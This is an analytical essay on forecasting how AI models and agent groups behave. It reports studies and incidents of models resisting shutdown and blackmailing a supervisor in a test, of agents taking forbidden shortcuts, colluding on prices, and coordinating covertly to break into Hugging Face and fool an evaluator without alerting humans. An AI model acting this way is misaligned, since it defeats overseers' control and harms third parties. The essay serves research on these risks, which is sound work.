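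The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless examples of unusual aesthetic tastes led to misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%), and training on a taste for toilet humour and the like led to them in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier experiment with misaligned code had found 4.0%. These results fit the erosion explanation because an odd taste in art seems unlikely to be a sign of malice. But erosion alone does not explain why Betley and colleagues found no effect from training on secure code, which was also narrow. Both processes may contribute, and rates of a few per cent may also include mistakes by the AI model that grades the answers.

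All of these accounts came after the discovery. They would be more convincing if they could predict the effects of new training data, and Ye and colleagues published their collection partly to make such tests possible. Their results give some reason for optimism, because 72% of the sets had the same side effect in all five of the other models they tried. The effect therefore seems to depend largely on the data, which a forecaster can read, and less on the particular network. The figure was lower, at 53%, for the sets that had fooled all three AI models.

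### How often a model will misbehave

A company can also try to predict how often a model will behave in some way without knowing why it does so. Testing alone can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test with 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing it, but ten million queries from users will produce it about ten times.

Jones and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query in a sample, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. Nearly all of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest one rises as the sample gets larger. They fit a curve to the highest values and extend it to the number of queries users will send. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.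 Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained.

The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones and that the curve will keep its shape. The alternative is to search for queries that cause the behaviour, but this may turn up cases too unusual to occur in practice, or miss the important ones. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

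OpenAI has compared its forecasts of how its models would behave with how they behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they repeated the count on its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

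This is prediction by running a copy, the exception that Vinge's principle has to allow for. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases in which a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in seven. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones would also get a high correlation.

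Assuming that nothing will change is a more demanding baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, and worse for most of the others. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, but used a method they had improved after the model's release.

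Their largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. The researchers calculate that a perfect reproduction would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Simulating real use will become harder as models spend more time using tools, because forecasters will then have to reproduce websites, files and other programs as well as conversations.

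The simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million, as Williams and colleagues point out, so an accurate forecast of common misbehaviour is little help with failures that must never happen even once.

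### Whether models resist being switched off

In 2008 Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would protect themselves unless something counteracted the tendency, but he had no system on which to test this. Since 2025 researchers have been able to test the prediction by giving a model a task and then threatening to switch it off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews what he considers the most comprehensive of these tests, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They had 13 models solve maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

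The models may have resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. They had been told to solve the problems, and nothing indicated that allowing the shutdown mattered more. When a further instruction told them to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its resistance to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions also explained how to comply, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. Presumably, models that strongly wanted to survive would have continued to resist.

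Defenders of the theory answer that it only requires a model to have a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a wish to survive for its own sake. On this view, a clear instruction only outweighs the model's reason to avoid shutdown for now. Developers also cannot write an instruction against every undesirable thing that might help with a task. The critics reply that an aim is much less dangerous if it comes from the current instructions and can be overridden by one more sentence than if it persists whatever people say. Both points seem right. The tests are good evidence that models try hard to finish the tasks they are given, but very weak evidence that they care about their own existence.

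Another objection is that the tests invite role-play. In one of them, Claude 4 read fictional emails which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anyone familiar with films about computers could have guessed this outcome, and the model had learned from a great many similar stories. Claude Opus 4 also readily supplied a familiar plot when Marks and colleagues started its working notes with words about hiding a secret goal. It continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that its training gave it any such goal.

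Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as coming from one or the other. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each type of standard test, and wrongly labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests.

The results matter even if the models were playing a part, because a model that can send real emails does the same damage either way, and real situations sometimes resemble stories. But the possibility of role-play makes the results a poor guide to how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary work, so researchers have looked for more realistic tests.

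*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a computer was due to be switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as taking another team's money or tampering with the shutdown controls. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut. Each model did every task in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs.

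The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and the rules allowed it in 18 of these. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers found only 11 runs in which a model clearly indicated that it might be in a test, and the model avoided the shortcut in ten of them. Models may also have suspected a test without writing it down.

The different versions of the tasks make it possible to check the theory in more detail. Each row covers 210 runs:

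| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with success critical and an existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

Models took the shortcut much more often when they needed it to finish the task, and hardly ever when it was useless, even though the rules allowed it. This fits the theory's central idea, since we would expect the same pattern from agents that choose their actions as means to an end.

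Raising the stakes did not lead models to take more shortcuts, and neither did describing the situation in existential terms. It was natural to forecast an increase if models weighed the importance of their goal against the rules or had a general drive to preserve themselves. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as the effect of blocking the official procedure.

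Bostrom's expectation that these tendencies would become easier to predict in more intelligent agents is also only partly supported. The three most capable models resisted the most in the maths test, which fits his expectation. But in the office tasks, two strong models never took the shortcut, and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, took it slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. How companies train their models seems to matter more than how capable the models are. Omohundro's wording allows for this, since training a model to obey instructions is one way of counteracting the tendency. But a forecaster would then need to know how well the training worked, which the theory can't be used to predict.

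The theory also did not specify what models would protect. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at two Californian universities found that seven models acted to prevent another model's shutdown, which is not self-preservation. One can explain this afterwards as loyalty copied from human characters, or as a misunderstanding of the task.

Thorstad argues that the evidence is still far from the most worrying case, in which an AI system resists shutdown while causing a catastrophe. The maths problems put nobody in danger, and an agent that gave some weight to human welfare might resist shutdown during a harmless quiz but comply when lives were at stake. He adds that the other models' results in Schlatter's test could count as evidence against widespread resistance, since the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions was largely confined to Grok 4. These are good reasons not to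 assume that 90% resistance in a quiz means 90% resistance in a disaster. But they don't justify expecting compliance in a disaster either, because no experiment has given a model both the power to cause one and good grounds for thinking the situation was real.

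## What groups of AI agents have done

OpenAI forecast a new model's behaviour by running the model on old conversations. Forecasting a group's behaviour this way requires running the whole group, because what each agent does depends on what the others have already done. Testing the members one at a time is much easier, but it may reveal little about what they will do together.

### Agreeing on a name

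Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. At each step, two agents were picked at random from a group of 24, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

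At first most pairs failed to match, but then one letter took over. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single letter by round 15, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement. This is a coordination problem, like the choice of railway gauge, and that explains the result well because the researchers rewarded agents for matching. Theorists had also foreseen the result, and a mathematical model from 2006 closely reproduces how fast the groups agreed. People had behaved similarly in an experiment published in 2015.

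The model is less helpful for predicting which letter will win. It gives every letter the same chance, but in the experiments some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between language models. When the list is the whole alphabet, groups settle on A because single agents strongly prefer it. But groups can also favour a letter that single agents don't. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no past games chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference, but groups of the same agents tended to settle on M.

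The bias comes from how agents respond to their past games. An agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, plays M next 85% of the time. If the same two games happened in the opposite order, it plays Q next only 45% of the time. Differences like this make M slightly more common, so agents succeed with it more often and keep using it.

The group's bias therefore comes from how the single agent behaves, but testing the agent's first move can't reveal it. A forecaster could instead record what one agent does after every possible history and use that to simulate the group. With two letters and a memory of five games, there are 4^5, or 1,024, full histories, which is manageable, but with ten letters there are 100^5, or ten billion.

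Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn an established letter, by adding agents that always played the other one. Theoretical models had put the tipping point between 10% and 40% of the group, and an experiment with people had found 25%. For language models, the tipping point ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24), depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The test conditions varied somewhat between models, but hardly enough to explain such a range. Theory correctly predicted that tipping points would exist, but predicted their sizes poorly.

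### Setting prices

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, but *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied agents that had no instruction to cooperate. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each uses its own GPT-4 agent to set its price in 300 successive periods. Each agent sees both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous period. It is told to maximise long-run profit and can communicate with the other agent only through prices.

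If each firm chose its best price for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents settled above 1.47 under both sets of instructions that the researchers tried. In the first set, the researchers told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The average price was substantially higher with the first set than with the second, and in some runs it exceeded even the monopoly price. With the second set it was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the researchers asked agents of both kinds whether a lower price would sell more, they said yes every time, so the second set gave them no new information.

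The theory of repeated games explains how such prices can last. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns 33.75 per period if both charge 1.92. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 earns about 41 in that period. If its rival then charges 1.47 forever, the first firm's best response is to match that price and earn 22.29. The firm therefore gains about 7 once but loses about 11 in every later period, so it will keep the high price if it values profit in the next period at more than about 40% of the same profit now. But charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium, as are many patterns in between, so the theory doesn't predict which price the agents will reach or how much a change of wording will affect it.

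It is also doubtful that the agents used the strategy the theory describes. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, agents with the first version of the instructions charged about 0.01 less in the next period, on average, and agents with the second version charged about 0.002 less. These responses are in the right direction but look far too small to make undercutting unprofitable, unless agents react much more strongly to large price cuts. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more.

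The prospect of a price war may affect the agents' prices more than actual punishment does. Fish and colleagues restarted runs from early periods after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. So the notes influence the price, though the agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences. A price increase could also be a costly signal that a firm is willing to keep prices high, but the experiment didn't test this.

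The researchers then told agents that profit is always better received sooner than later. They expected rational agents to charge less, as people had done in an earlier experiment, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. This conflicts with the theory less than it seems to, because the researchers didn't tell the agents how much better sooner is, and by the calculation above, a firm has to be very impatient before undercutting pays.

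Many people had foreseen the general problem. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites warnings about pricing algorithms from 2016 and 2018, and in 2020 economists showed that a simpler learning program could learn to charge high prices after long training. The problem has also persisted after GPT-4. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the first version of the instructions charged 1.79 on average. A shopkeeper could not have discovered the problem by asking the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

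### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use one particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

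According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be done in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

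*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any of the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers, so they spent the following days trying to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR understands that OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Someone who saw only the break-in could hardly have guessed that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

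METR had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To follow an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

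The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting closely. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents and exaggerate how well they coordinated.

Tests of single agents gave some reason to expect cheating. In the office tasks described earlier, models broke the rules much more often when the official procedure was blocked, and an impossible task is an extreme case of a blocked procedure. But those tests couldn't show how cheating would spread through a group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts. One noted this, then reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."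 METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Coordination explains much of how the agents organised themselves. For example, they began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Another agent apparently reinvented the idea a few hours later, and it spread. Agents also posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. These customs sometimes restrained the agents. When one asked whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied.

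Signalling explains less of what these agents did, because they had much the same goals and generally seem to have trusted one another's messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which show who sent a message but not whether the sender is competent or honest.

The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is harder to explain. If each agent cared only about its own score, we would expect it to leave risky work to others and use their results. METR didn't notice any agents doing this. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. One of them wrote, "We should obey collective."

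There are at least three possible reasons. Many agents thought they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little to give up. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents. And since most of the agents were copies of the same model, nearly all of them would have shared a tendency to help. No one has properly tested these explanations. METR's investigation didn't cover the agents' training, and METR couldn't run the research model again because OpenAI had deactivated it.

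OpenAI had some warning that agents would communicate. Several researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. In early July, heavy use of the same software system caused an outage, and OpenAI wiped the messages on 6 July before restarting its tests the next day. The scale of what followed was less expected. One of the investigators titled her Planned Obsolescence essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

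A reader of that essay suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it fits most of what METR found. Someone who reasoned this way beforehand could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would seek help and try to influence their scores, but not an attack on Hugging Face, which depended on what the agents happened to read and find.

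### Moltbook

METR could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. People trying to explain the strange posts on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, usually had only the posts. Some of these were about "Crustafarianism", a religion with ideas about memory and identity. A person may have told an agent to write about such a religion. If agents invented it among themselves, one could ask whether it served to signal loyalty or to coordinate a group.

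Researchers disagree about how much this possibility matters. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes over two million registered agents and says that no human users take part in the interaction. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that the public record alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from the agents. This caution seems justified, because an agent can publish a post without human help and still be following its owner's instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, also cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

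Much of the activity was also less social than it looked. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, when over a third of the messages were exact copies of a few popular templates and 93.5% of comments received no reply. Like human social networks, the network had a few very active members and short chains of contact between any two members. But many kinds of network have these features, so they are weak evidence that the agents formed a society.

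*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more signs of social behaviour. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and they objected when others broke a community's customs. The increase in posting could mean that agents seek approval, as people do, but it could also have come from owners who were pleased with a popular post and told their agents to write more.

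Changes to the forum's own instructions offer a better way to separate causes. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that new hard limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer advice. It attributes the number of posts, comments and upvotes to the instructions, because these numbers changed when the instructions did. The agents' flattering tone, limited vocabulary and similar identities stayed the same, so it attributes them to the underlying models. This test is sensible, but it covers instructions given to all agents, so it can't be used to find out what a particular owner told a particular agent.

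Instructions, copying and the models' habits are therefore simpler explanations for most activity on Moltbook than signalling or coordination. Nobody has shown which of them accounts for Crustafarianism. Someone who knew that language models learn from human writing could have predicted that agents on a forum would write posts like those on human forums, perhaps including some about religion. Whether anyone could have predicted this particular religion depends on who thought of it. If a person did, a forecaster would have needed to know about that person rather than about the agents.
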